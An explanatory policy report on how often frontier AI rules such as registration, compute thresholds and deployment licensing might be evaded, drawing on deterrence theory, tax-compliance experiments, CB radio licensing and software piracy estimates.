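# What Routine Evasion of Technology Licensing Rules Predicts for Frontier AI Controls

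## Registration, compute thresholds and deployment licences, and what it means to evade them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and only a few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train them. Since 2023 governments have begun writing rules for these models that resemble older technology licensing rules. A developer may have to tell the authorities what it has built, accept extra duties once a model passes a certain size, or ask permission before release. People have long broken the older rules. Pirate stations broadcast without a radio licence, firms install more copies of a program than they paid for, and traders ship restricted chips under false paperwork. If developers broke frontier AI rules as often as people break other technology licensing rules, how often would that be?

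How often AI rules are evaded depends on what is counted and on the rule, since some are in force and others are still drafts.

### The three controls

Model registration requires a developer to tell a public authority that a model exists and to supply specified facts about it. For example, under Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), which is in force, a company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). The company must do so within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will.

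New York's version, which starts on 1 January 2027, is closer to a register of companies. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's identity and contact details and, if it is privately held, its owners. The department could learn nothing about a particular model from an up-to-date statement.

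A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. California's SB 53 sets it at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, but does not require developers to get permission at any stage. Any company that has trained or started training a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified one. It must also notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. According to The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property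 damage. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation.

Under deployment licensing, nobody may release a model until officials allow it. China comes nearest to this. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, and the law firm White & Case explains that some providers must carry out a security assessment and complete a regulatory filing before launch. The duty applies to services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization". Chinese officials call the step a filing, but it works much like a licence, since the provider cannot lawfully open the service before completing it. However, the duty has no computing threshold, and the Measures do not apply to an organisation that builds a generative model without offering it to the public in China.

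Outside China, full deployment licensing is mostly a proposal. No American state requires official approval before a model is released. Neither does the EU, although the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model afterwards.

Under the main federal bill in the United States, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. That subsection gives the official who receives the statement no power to reject it, so it creates a registration requirement with a strong penalty clause rather than a licence. Another part of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional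 order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Defying an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

The Senate has discussed a bill that may go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes terms that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold. This affects how evasion is measured, because a company that quietly releases a model breaks a licensing rule on the day of release, but under an emergency power it breaks no rule until it receives an order.

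### Where each rule stands in December 2026

| Rule | Main duty | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures | Security assessment and filing before launch | Public services able to sway opinion | In force since August 2023 |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Notify the Commission of the model | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
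| California, SB 53 | Transparency reports, incident reports; a risk framework for large companies | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar duties, plus a disclosure statement for large companies | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, S.B. 315 | Published safety protocols, incident reports | Developers of large frontier models | Law since mid-2026 |
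| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Registration, audits, emergency orders | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, in three tiers | In House committees |
| Senate draft | Duty of care; power to block a release | Developers of the most advanced models | No published text |

The California, New York and Illinois laws overlap heavily. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the last changes brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes Illinois's later law as building on the other two and adding its own requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites all three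 laws, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as signs of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

The California, New York and Illinois laws may not last in their present form. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's office says that clause targets these three laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's introduction and referral to two committees on 23 July 2026 and nothing after that. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), AI bills were still in committee as members looked ahead to the new Congress in January, when any bill that has not passed dies.

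The Senate talks are further behind. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that they were at a standstill, with no committee action possible before the November election. A federal programme of voluntary agency reviews for new frontier models already exists, set up by an executive order that President Trump signed in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A company that declines a voluntary review has broken no rule, so the programme cannot produce a noncompliance rate.

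For now, only China, the EU and California have AI rules that anyone could be breaking, and New York's are about to take effect.

### How developers count training computation

Most of these rules depend on a number that only the developer can measure directly. The usual estimate multiplies four quantities:

training computation = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × training time in seconds

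Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Take a run on 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common AI processor. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision usual in training. Suppose the run achieves 40% of that and lasts 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

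20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10^25

This run passes the European threshold after about two weeks and never reaches the Californian one. If better engineers got 65% utilisation from the same chips over the same 90 days, the total would be about 1.01 × 10^26 and SB 53 would apply. An outsider who knew the exact size of the data centre and the exact length of the run therefore could not tell whether the model crossed the Californian threshold. The developer's logs would show this, and the records of a cloud company that rented out the chips might too.

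The FRONTIER Act counts computing for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. IRMI, an insurance-industry publisher, describes a New York definition that also starts from the original training run. On the figures above, the first developer could cross 10^26 with another 55 days of reinforcement learning on the same chips, without starting a new model. It is less clear whether the original run counts towards a company's total when the company fine-tunes a model that somebody else trained, because the bill includes computing for "the original training run" without specifying whose run it has to be.

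The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. That could matter a good deal as developers learn to build capable models with less computation.

### Four kinds of behaviour that look alike

Suppose a regulator discovers that a powerful model exists and that nobody reported it. Several quite different things may have happened.

Noncompliance, the broadest term, covers any failure to do what a rule requires, deliberate or not. If a Californian developer reports a safety incident on day 20 because its staff took two weeks to recognise it as one, that is noncompliance and probably nothing worse.

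Evasion is noncompliance that the developer intends and hides. A company that trains a model with 1.3 × 10^26 operations, edits its logs to show 9 × 10^25 and publishes nothing has evaded SB 53.

Avoidance is lawful. A company that plans to stop a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under California's law for that model, however capable it turns out to be. Companies can also avoid duties because of their size. A laboratory that spends $2 billion on AI development over three years and has $100 million in revenue falls below the revenue threshold for California's heavier duties. It would still be a "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act, which requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the preceding 36 months, so the same conduct can be avoidance under one law and noncompliance under the other.

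Diversion concerns goods, as when a distributor declares a data centre in Malaysia as the destination for a shipment of AI chips and then sends the servers on to China. This breaks export controls but none of the three AI controls, though it still affects the AI controls because a regulator who does not know where the chips are has little idea who could be training a model above a threshold.

Whether a developer is avoiding a rule or evading it can depend on which compute the law counts. Suppose a developer stops its first training run at 9 × 10^25 operations, releases the model, and later adds reinforcement learning that uses another 2 × 10^25. If the law counted only the first run, this would be avoidance. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts both stages, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so the developer would have the duties of a frontier developer, and concealing the second stage would be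 evasion.

### A share of what?

Evasion rates from different fields are often percentages of different things, and the choice of base can change a figure by a factor of ten or more. For example, ten developers above a threshold might have 40 covered models between them. The largest trained 12 of the models and used 60% of the computation, while the smallest trained one model and used 1%. If only the smallest fails to register, then 10% of developers, 2.5% of models and 1% of computation are in breach. If only the largest fails to register, the figures are 10%, 30% and 60%.

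Research on other technologies uses all of these bases. Radio surveys tend to count people or stations, audits of app stores count apps, and estimates of chip smuggling count computing power. A 20% rate from one of them does not mean that 20% of frontier developers would break a rule, and in a group of ten, each company accounts for ten percentage points. A low rate is more useful as a probability. If each of ten developers has a 5% chance of breaking a rule in a given year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Whether the 5% or the 40% matters more depends on what the rule is for. Coverage of 95% is good for a register that gives officials an overview of the industry, but a licence meant to keep one dangerous model off the market could fail because of a single company.

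Counting violations the way the law does can also mislead. Under the FRONTIER Act's main penalty clause, each day that a violation continues is a separate violation. A company that published one report 30 days late would have committed 30 violations, so it would look worse in a table of violations than ten companies that were each two days late, which would have committed 20 in total.

### Violations that nobody finds

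The second problem is that official counts include only discovered violations. The detection rate is the share of all violations that the authorities or outsiders find, so the true number is the recorded number divided by the detection rate. If an agency finds 5 violators among 100 regulated companies and catches half of them, the true number is 10. If it catches one in ten, the true number is 50. The agency's records are the same in both cases. The detection rate also changes over time, so a rise in recorded violations may mean that more companies are breaking the rule or that the agency has hired more inspectors.

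Violations of some duties in these laws are much easier to detect than others. Anyone can check whether a developer published a transparency report alongside a public release, but an unreported training run or a safety incident inside a company may be known only to its staff. SB 53's protections for employees who report violations matter partly because they help detect violations that outsiders cannot see.

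Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would publish a list of the large developers that had filed a statement. Companies that should have filed but did not would be missing from it, so nobody could use the list alone to count the violators or all the companies with a duty to file. Someone would have to estimate both numbers from other evidence, such as chip sales, electricity use or the quality of the models on the market.

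## Theory and field experiments on why regulated parties comply

A low detection rate hides violations from the official count. It may also cause more of them, because a company deciding whether to obey a rule can guess how likely the authorities are to catch it. The standard economic theory of lawbreaking starts from that guess. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated an offence as a choice like any other: people commit it when they expect to end up better off than they would by putting the same time and money to lawful use. Becker wrote the value of an offence as:

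EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is what the offender gets from the offence, and f is the punishment converted into money. U turns money into wellbeing, so EU is how well off the offender expects to be on average. For a company that cares only about average profit and neither seeks nor avoids risk, the condition for breaking a rule becomes:

G > p × F

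G is the gain from breaking the rule rather than obeying it, p is the probability that the authorities discover and punish the violation, and F is the penalty the company would pay.

The economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to income tax in 1972. Suppose the tax rate is 30%, and anyone caught hiding income must pay the tax plus a fine of 75% of that tax. Hiding a dollar saves 30 cents up front and costs 52.5 cents if the tax office finds it. Cheating therefore saves money on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 57%. Few tax offices audit close to 57% of returns, so the theory predicts that nearly everyone will cheat. Most people in rich countries don't, and much of the later research tries to explain why.

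### A fine against a week of sales

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $50 billion has a new AI product that would add 1% to that revenue, or $500 million a year. Releasing the product a week earlier is worth $500 million ÷ 52, or about $9.6 million (G). Suppose also that the company can gain that week by skipping the transparency report that California's SB 53 requires, and that the state is certain to notice (p = 1) and to impose the maximum fine of $1 million (F). The company then comes out $8.6 million ahead by breaking the law.

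The $9.6 million is revenue, and profit would be smaller. If the company spends 60 cents to earn each dollar, the gain falls to about $3.8 million, still nearly four times the fine. The one-week delay may also be an overestimate, since staff who start the report early need not delay the launch at all.

The same fine deters a smaller company much more. With revenue of $500 million and the same 1% boost, a week of the boost is worth about $96,000, so a $1 million fine deters if the chance of paying it is above roughly 10%. If detection is certain, the fine equals a week's gain for a company with $5.2 billion in revenue. A flat maximum fine therefore deters the largest companies least, and they are also the most likely to train the most capable models.

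Becker's analysis suggests catching more violators or punishing them harder. In the simple formula, doubling p and doubling F have the same effect, and raising F is cheaper because it needs no extra inspectors. But Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when a punishment looks excessive. Statutory caps also limit F. Under SB 53, no amount of inspection can raise the expected fine above $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act's proposed penalty for defying an emergency order, up to $10 million per violation per day, would come to $70 million over the same week. That would outweigh a $9.6 million gain if the chance of paying it were above 14%. F is the sum a company expects to pay, which may be well below the legal maximum, as the record of radio fines shows.

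### Costs beyond the fine

The worked example makes lawbreaking look like an easy decision, and for a large AI company it probably isn't. A fuller version of the condition is:

G > p × (F + L) + M

L is every other loss that follows discovery, and M is what obeying the law is worth to the company even if nobody would ever discover a violation.

For a big company L may be far larger than F. Banks and government agencies may drop a supplier that ignored a safety law. A plaintiff suing over harm caused by the model could cite the missing report as evidence of carelessness. The share price may fall too. At a market value of $500 billion, a fall of 0.002% costs shareholders $10 million, more than the extra week was worth. Nobody can say in advance whether the price would fall by 0.002%, by 2% or not at all, so L is both important and very hard to estimate. G is also uncertain, because in a race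 between two laboratories a week's lead might win customers who stay for years.

Staff who report violations raise the probability of detection, p. Hiding a large training run for weeks would require many engineers, managers and contractors to stay silent. If 100 people know about the run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

M stands for the wish to obey the law. Becker's 1968 model allows for it, since one variable combines influences such as "law-abidingness" and a person's willingness to commit an illegal act. So a company that obeys an unenforced rule doesn't refute the theory. But an analyst who is free to pick any value of M can explain any behaviour after the fact. Measuring M requires a setting where p is known to be zero, and measuring the effect of p requires changing it at random. Two tax experiments come close to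 these conditions.

### Random audits in Denmark

Tax authorities normally audit returns that look suspicious, so their results reveal little about other filers. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) used a stratified and representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. Half were randomly selected for thorough audits, and the other half were not audited. The following year, randomly chosen filers in both groups received letters threatening an audit. The first year's audits measured how much ordinary filers evade, and the second year's returns showed whether an audit, or the threat of one, changed what people declared.

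Kleven and colleagues found that tax evasion in Denmark depended mostly on who reported the income. Employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax office, and the evasion rate on such income was well below 1%. The rate was around 40% on income that only the taxpayer reported, such as self-employment earnings. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties.

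Few people cheat even though audits are rare, largely because the audit rate is a poor measure of p, the probability of being caught. A wage earner who understates a salary contradicts a figure the tax office already holds, so p is close to 1 even without an audit. For a self-employed plumber paid in cash, who may be just as honest, p is close to the audit rate.

Kleven and colleagues assigned audits at random, but not third-party reporting. People who want to hide income may choose work that lets them do it, which would widen the gap between the two rates. The response to the letters is stronger evidence because the recipients were chosen at random.

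### American figures on reporting by third parties

The United States shows a similar pattern in a much larger tax system. According to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), a publication of the federal tax agency, misreporting varies with what the agency can see:

| Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Third parties report it and withhold tax (wages) | 1% |
| Third parties report it but do not withhold tax | 6% |
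| Little or no third-party reporting (for example, sole proprietors) | 55% |

The percentages are shares of income, not of taxpayers, so the last row does not mean that 55% of sole proprietors cheat. They also include honest mistakes, so they measure noncompliance rather than evasion. Most of the difference is between the second and third rows, which differ only in whether someone else reports the income to the agency. Withholding, where the employer pays the tax before the worker receives the wage, removes most of the remaining noncompliance.

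These are still the latest figures, although they rest on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. The IRS has delayed the update due in autumn 2025, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. Johnson was the agency's chief data officer when it published the 2022 projections.

People and companies in the United States paid about 85% of the tax they owed voluntarily and on time, and that share has barely changed. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that audit rates fell at every income level between tax years 2010 and 2019. The stable share does not show that fewer audits did no harm, because the projections assume that reporting behaviour has stayed the same since 2014–2016 and so could not have shown a decline in honesty. The press release, IRS (2024), attributes the growth in unpaid tax to the economy and not to any change in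 taxpayers' behaviour, but it relies on the same assumption.

Many duties in the new AI laws resemble a sole proprietor's income in that no third party has to report on them. SB 53, for example, puts its duties on developers, not on the cloud companies that rent chips to them. But the 55% figure doesn't carry over, because a frontier developer has staff, electricity contracts and usually a public product, which make a violation harder to hide than a plumber's cash payment. The tax evidence is also weakest for companies. The IRS warns that its projections do not fully represent noncompliance with the corporate income tax, because it lacks the data.

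### Compliance from norms

Some researchers think the deterrence model gets the main cause of compliance wrong. In their view, often associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, most people and firms obey most rules because they think they ought to, because others do, or because they accept the authority's right to make the rule. Heavy threats could then backfire by suggesting that only fools comply. The high rate of tax payment under light auditing used to be the standard evidence for this view, but the Danish results weaken that evidence considerably because wage earners had little chance to cheat.

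A tax with no enforcement gives a better test. Members of the Protestant church in part of Bavaria owe a local church tax of €5 to €100 a year, depending on income. They calculate the amount themselves and pay by bank transfer. The church has the legal right to check payments against state income tax records, which would expose every underpayment, but it had never done so. In *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance*, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2014) linked the two sets of records and could see exactly who had paid what they owed.

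About 20% of members paid at least the full amount. J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, a summary by a research network that runs randomised trials, reports that 92% of the rest paid nothing. The simple formula predicts that nobody would pay when p is zero, so the 20% who paid at least what they owed are evidence for M. Dwenger and colleagues also found that unusually many people paid exactly the sum due. Guilt or generosity would spread payments over a range of amounts, so this cluster suggests that these people wanted to do what the law required and no more.

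For the 2012 tax year, the researchers then randomly assigned 35,603 taxpayers to receive either the usual letter or one of twelve variations. Telling people that the church would not check changed little, so they seem to have known already. Letters announcing possible audits raised payments among those who had previously underpaid but had little effect on those who had paid in full. The strongest threat was a 50% chance of an audit for anyone who paid €10 or less, with no audit for anyone who paid more. Moral appeals and information about what others paid had weak effects. Offers of public recognition or a lottery prize led previous underpayers to pay less, perhaps because a reward made the tax look voluntary.

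Not all of the 80% were deliberately evading the tax. J-PAL reports that a shorter letter with the deadline and tax schedule on its first page raised underpayers' contributions by 43%, without any threat. Some had probably never read the old letter properly, and clearer instructions reduced their noncompliance.

It is unclear how much of this applies to firms. The sums were trivial, most members rarely went to church, and the payers were private individuals. A company's managers answer to shareholders, which might lower M, but large companies also employ lawyers to keep them within the rules. Norms clearly exist, and in the one setting here that isolates them, they were enough to make about one person in five comply.

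### Predictions for technology licensing

The two views fit together if a population contains some parties who obey regardless and others who calculate:

noncompliance rate = (1 − s) × q

Here s is the share who would comply without any enforcement, and q is the share of the rest who would gain on balance by breaking the rule. For the Bavarian church tax, s was about 0.2 and q was close to 1. In other fields neither number is known, but the deterrence model implies four things about q.

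Evasion should rise with the number of regulated parties if the enforcement agency's budget stays the same. An agency that can carry out 50 thorough inspections a year, each with an 80% chance of exposing a violation, would catch 40% of violators among 100 companies and 0.4% among 10,000 if it chose targets at random.

Evasion is also likely to rise as it gets easier to hide, because inspections then find less. Companies are therefore likely to hide training runs more often than they fail to publish required reports.

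The price gap between lawful and unlawful supply affects compliance through G. A design studio that needs 200 copies of a program at $500 each saves $100,000 by using unlicensed ones. If the expected penalty is $50,000, copying pays. If the publisher cuts the price to $100, the saving drops to $20,000 and copying no longer pays, although neither the law nor its enforcement has changed. Smuggled goods, by contrast, cost the buyer more than the lawful price because no lawful seller will deliver, and the trader keeps the difference.

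Reliance on self-declaration is the predictor of evasion with the best evidence, which comes from both Denmark and the United States. Evasion should be much higher where the regulated party is the only source of the facts than where an outsider, such as a bank or distributor, also reports them.

If norms matter most, s is close to 1 and these four factors should make little difference. Noncompliance would instead depend on whether people think a rule is fair and whether they understand it. A cheaper lawful product or a new technical check would barely change the noncompliance rate, since most people would already be complying for other reasons.

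## Counts of unlicensed radio and software use

When a licensing system has millions of users, a shortage of inspections encourages evasion and makes it hard to count. People still tried to count it for Citizens Band radio in the United States and for personal computer software. Radio inspectors checked trucks for licences. A software trade group estimated how many programs people had installed and subtracted the number they had acquired legally.

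### Truckers on Citizens Band

Citizens Band, or CB, is a short-distance voice radio service for the general public. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, opened the most popular version of CB in 1958 on frequencies that suited cheap equipment. Users needed a licence, but they did not have to show why they needed a radio, and by 1975 an FCC examiner spent about two minutes on each application.

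Citizens Band rules limited conversations to five minutes, banned hobby chat and required operators to announce their call signs. Many used nicknames such as Silver Fox instead. GAO's *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975) found that missing call signs made up about a quarter of the 9,600 violations the FCC cited in the 1974 fiscal year. The real total was much higher, because the FCC often heard offenders it could not identify. Tracing one station with direction-finding equipment could take an hour, and the FCC could afford only four of the 13 travelling teams it had planned for this work.

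When FCC staff inspected trucks fitted with CB sets, nearly 57% of the operators had no licence. The staff identified about 2,200 unlicensed truckers that fiscal year, so if all of those came from the inspections, they checked around 3,900 drivers. The 57% is the best figure in the audit because its base is clear, but it is probably too high for CB users in general. Truckers routinely used CB to warn each other about police radar and open weighing stations, which gave them a reason to stay anonymous. On the other hand, the FCC carried out some of its truck inspections at weighing stations, and drivers with a radio could have heard about those in time to avoid them, so the inspections may have missed some unlicensed truckers.

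There was no reliable count of unlicensed use for CB as a whole. The FCC estimated that about a third of serious violators had no licence, and other estimates ran from 50% to 80% of all violators. These are shares of violators, not of all users. If 30 of every 100 users have no licence and 14 of the 70 licence holders break some other rule, then 30 of the 44 violators, or 68%, are unlicensed. So the 50–80% estimates are compatible with only a minority of users being unlicensed.

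### Fines for licence holders only

A licence made its holder easier to punish. Since 1962 the FCC had been able to fine operators $100 for each rule they wilfully broke, up to $500, but only if they held a licence. Unlicensed operators who did the same things normally received a warning letter. The FCC could ask the Justice Department to prosecute them, but it considered this too severe for most cases. After enforcement drives in 1974, 29 truckers pleaded guilty or were found guilty.

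The FCC collected little even from the licence holders it fined. In fiscal years 1972 to 1974 it assessed 2,272 fines worth $488,000, an average of about $215. Operators paid 1,377 of them, for a total of $105,902, or about $47 per fine assessed. Part of the gap arose because the FCC often cut $100 fines to $25. It also rarely took non-payers to court, because federal prosecutors did not want such small cases, and it had no power to revoke a licence over an unpaid fine.

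In the deterrence model's terms, F was about $47 for a licence holder and close to zero for most people without a licence. Someone who wanted to boost a transmitter's power with an illegal amplifier, which cost less than $85, had good reasons not to register, because registering cost $20 for five years and came with a call sign that the FCC could trace to a name and address. The honest user got little in return except the knowledge of obeying the law, which is M in the model.

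GAO wanted Congress to correct this imbalance, and the FCC asked for the power to fine unlicensed operators. The FCC was still asking the following year, when FCC commissioner Quello (1976) wrote in a newspaper article, *C B Radio*, that relying on the Justice Department led to less enforcement than desirable.

The FRONTIER Act would avoid the crudest form of this mistake, because failing to file would itself be a violation, but a subtler form could remain. A developer that files identifies itself to the government as a company to audit, while one that does not file can be fined only after somebody notices it. Filing therefore raises a developer's chance of being caught violating the law's other requirements, so a company that expects to violate them has a reason not to file.

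### A cheaper licence during a craze

Early in 1975 the FCC cut the fee for a five-year licence from $20 to $4. In the six months through June, the number of licences rose 36%, from 1.1 million to 1.5 million. GAO thought the lower fee should encourage some unlicensed operators to register. The deterrence model predicts the same, since the fee is part of what an unlicensed operator saves.

But CB was becoming a craze at the same time. Quello reported that applications reached about 600,000 a month in 1976, long after the price had changed. A guide for CB users (AP, 1977) estimated that 20 million sets were in use. A one-off saving of $16 might have caused a jump in registrations, but it seems unlikely to have caused growth on that scale. Most of the increase probably came from people who had just bought a radio.

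The growth in licences doesn't show that compliance improved, either, because nobody counted the unlicensed users at the start or the end. If there had been 1.1 million unlicensed users alongside the 1.1 million licences at the start, and 1.8 million alongside the 1.5 million at the end, the unlicensed share would have risen from 50% to 55% even as the number of licences grew.

Some of the illegal use came from licensing delays rather than money or the fear of fines. Quello wrote that long waits for licences had "often resulted in illegal, unlicensed operation". The FCC responded with an interim permit that let new owners transmit as soon as they had posted their applications. This made many people compliant without changing what they did, since they would have switched on their new radios anyway. The register also had faults. Between 5,000 and 6,000 paid-up applications were stuck at the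 FCC because the post office could not deliver them, often because the applicant had moved or given a wrong address.

Violations also drove away lawful users. GAO surveyed businesses whose CB licences were about to expire and got 339 usable replies to 588 questionnaires. Of those who answered the question, 31% did not intend to renew and another 12% were undecided. Among those not renewing, 80% blamed channels full of chatter. When lawful users leave, the share of violators rises even if nobody new breaks the rules. Something similar could happen in frontier AI if careful companies stopped releasing models in a state because rivals there ignored the law, although AI developers don't share a channel with their competitors.

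### The identification code and the end of licensing

The FCC's main problem was finding out who was transmitting, so in February 1975 it began considering a requirement that every new CB set send an automatic identification code. The code would have helped engineers trace a transmitter even if its owner never gave a call sign.

The FCC listed several weaknesses in its comments to GAO. A code identifies a radio, so the FCC would still have needed a register of owners, who would have had to update it whenever they sold a set. The rule would not have applied to the millions of sets already in use, and the FCC expected that it would take six to eight years for most transmitters to have the code. Some operators would alter their sets to defeat it. Any scheme for tagging AI chips would face similar problems, because chips also change hands and stay in use for years.

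The licensing system ended in 1983. FCC's *Amendment of Parts 80 and 87 of the Commission's Rules* (1996) states that the change removed the individual licence requirement for about 6 million holders of CB and radio-control licences. The rate of unlicensed use then fell to zero because operating without a licence was no longer an offence. Mass evasion may have contributed to the change, but processing millions of applications would have been a burden even if every user had complied.

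The FCC gave up on identifying millions of CB users but kept a check on the much smaller number of companies that make radios. According to its current page on CB, operators may now use a nickname on the air, but makers must still have their transmitters certified, and users may not add an amplifier.

### Subtracting sales from installations

Unlicensed software use can't be monitored over the air as radio use can, so it has to be estimated. The best-known estimates come from BSA, a software trade group, working with the market research firm IDC. TorrentFreak's *PC Software Piracy Decreases Worldwide But Remains Rampant* (2018) reports that, according to BSA's 2018 survey, 37% of the software installed on personal computers worldwide in 2017 was unlicensed, down from 39% two years earlier. BSA valued the unlicensed software at $46.3 billion.

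BSA did not observe any of that software directly. BSA's *Methodology* explains that IDC estimated how many programs people installed in a year and how many they acquired legally, and treated the difference as unlicensed. Its formulas reduce to:

unlicensed rate = 1 − V ÷ (P × N × L)

N is the number of PCs that received software during the year, and L is the average number of programs installed on each, which BSA calls the software load. V is the value of the legal software market, and P is the average price of a program, including free ones.

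In a hypothetical country, 6 million PCs received five programs each, or 30 million in total. The legal market was worth $900 million and the average price was $50, so people acquired 18 million programs legally. The other 12 million, or 40%, were unlicensed. BSA would value them at 12 million × $50 = $600 million.

L comes from a survey, and P is a blend of retail prices, bulk discounts, copies sold with new computers and free programs. Small errors in either have a large effect on the result:

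| Programs per PC (L) | Average price (P) | Unlicensed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | $45 | 26% |
| 5 | $50 | 40% |
| 5.5 | $50 | 45% |
| 5.5 | $55 | 50% |

The estimate falls from 40% to 26% if both inputs are 10% too low, and rises to 50% if both are 10% too high. IDC knew the price was a weak point, and from 2011 it had analysts in 25 countries collect extra price data to check its figures.

### Who produced the figures, and how reliable they are

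For its 2018 edition, BSA collected more than 20,000 responses from PC users in 32 countries but published rates of unlicensed software use for more than 110 countries and regions. IDC estimated the software load in the unsurveyed countries from surveyed ones with similar characteristics. Geist (2009), a Canadian law professor, objected that BSA had announced a fall in Canada's rate from 33% to 32% without surveying Canadian companies or users that year. BSA's Canadian committee had used the figure to call for stronger copyright law. A one-point change in a rate projected from other countries is not evidence that unlicensed use in Canada fell.

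This problem affects the worldwide figure less, since the countries in each survey account for more than 85% of software installed. The reported changes over time are more doubtful. BSA switched consultants and methods around 2002–03, and *On the Reliability of Software Piracy Statistics* (Png, 2010) found that the average yearly fall in published rates slowed from 2.0 percentage points to 1.1 after the switch. It also concluded that the new method had inflated rates by almost 4 points on average, twice the fall BSA reported between 2015 and 2017.

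*The Economist* attacked BSA's piracy figures in 2005 under the headline "BSA or just BS?". Brainstorm (2005), a South African technology magazine, summarised the complaint: the samples might be unrepresentative, and the figures relied on assumptions about how much software a PC holds. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported BSA's reply that it was ridiculous to suggest an industry would exaggerate piracy for political ends.

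However, BSA had an interest in high numbers because it lobbied for stricter law and represented companies that sell licences. BSA (2018) announced the survey with advice that businesses should find and remove unlicensed programs to protect themselves from cyberattacks. The many judgements behind P and L leave room for bias that outsiders would struggle to find, although BSA's interest doesn't show that its figures are wrong.

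GAO's *Intellectual Property*, a 2010 review of piracy and counterfeiting estimates, was less critical of BSA than *The Economist* had been. It called BSA's data set "enviable" and quoted its 20% rate for the United States in 2008. The experts interviewed for the review doubted BSA's projections to unsurveyed countries and objected to its assumption that every unlicensed copy replaced a sale. The second objection applies to BSA's estimate of lost revenue but not to its rate, since a copy is unlicensed whether or not its user would have paid for it.

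The 2017 figures are also old, so applying the 37% to 2026 means guessing how much the move to online subscriptions has reduced copying since then.

### A direct count of Windows copies

Computers that received automatic Windows updates reported which product key had activated them, so Microsoft could count unlicensed copies without estimating loads or prices. *The Nature and Incidence of Software Piracy* (Athey and Stern, 2015) used these reports from 10 million machines running Windows 7 in 2011 and 2012. Both economists were consulting researchers at Microsoft Research at the time.

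"The Nature and Incidence of Software Piracy", a study of Windows 7, counted a machine as pirated only if it failed every licence check, and each failure needed clear evidence. For example, one leaked key belonged to the computer maker Dell, so a machine from another company that used it could not be legitimate. Just over 25% of machines were pirated. The average of the 95 countries' rates was higher, at 38%, because it gave small countries with high rates the same weight as large ones with low rates. The rate was below 3% in Japan and near 80% in Georgia. The true rates were probably higher, since people with pirated copies may avoid automatic updates.

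The results fit parts of the deterrence model. Piracy was much lower on computers from leading manufacturers, which usually install Windows on the computers they sell. A few manufacturers can therefore provide paid copies to millions of buyers, although some of the difference may arise because people who plan to pirate Windows buy computers without it. Price mattered in a less obvious way. Nearly 70% of the copies of Windows Ultimate, the most advanced version, were pirated. Athey and Stern doubted that selling a cheap basic version would reduce piracy much, because pirates could already get the most advanced version for free.

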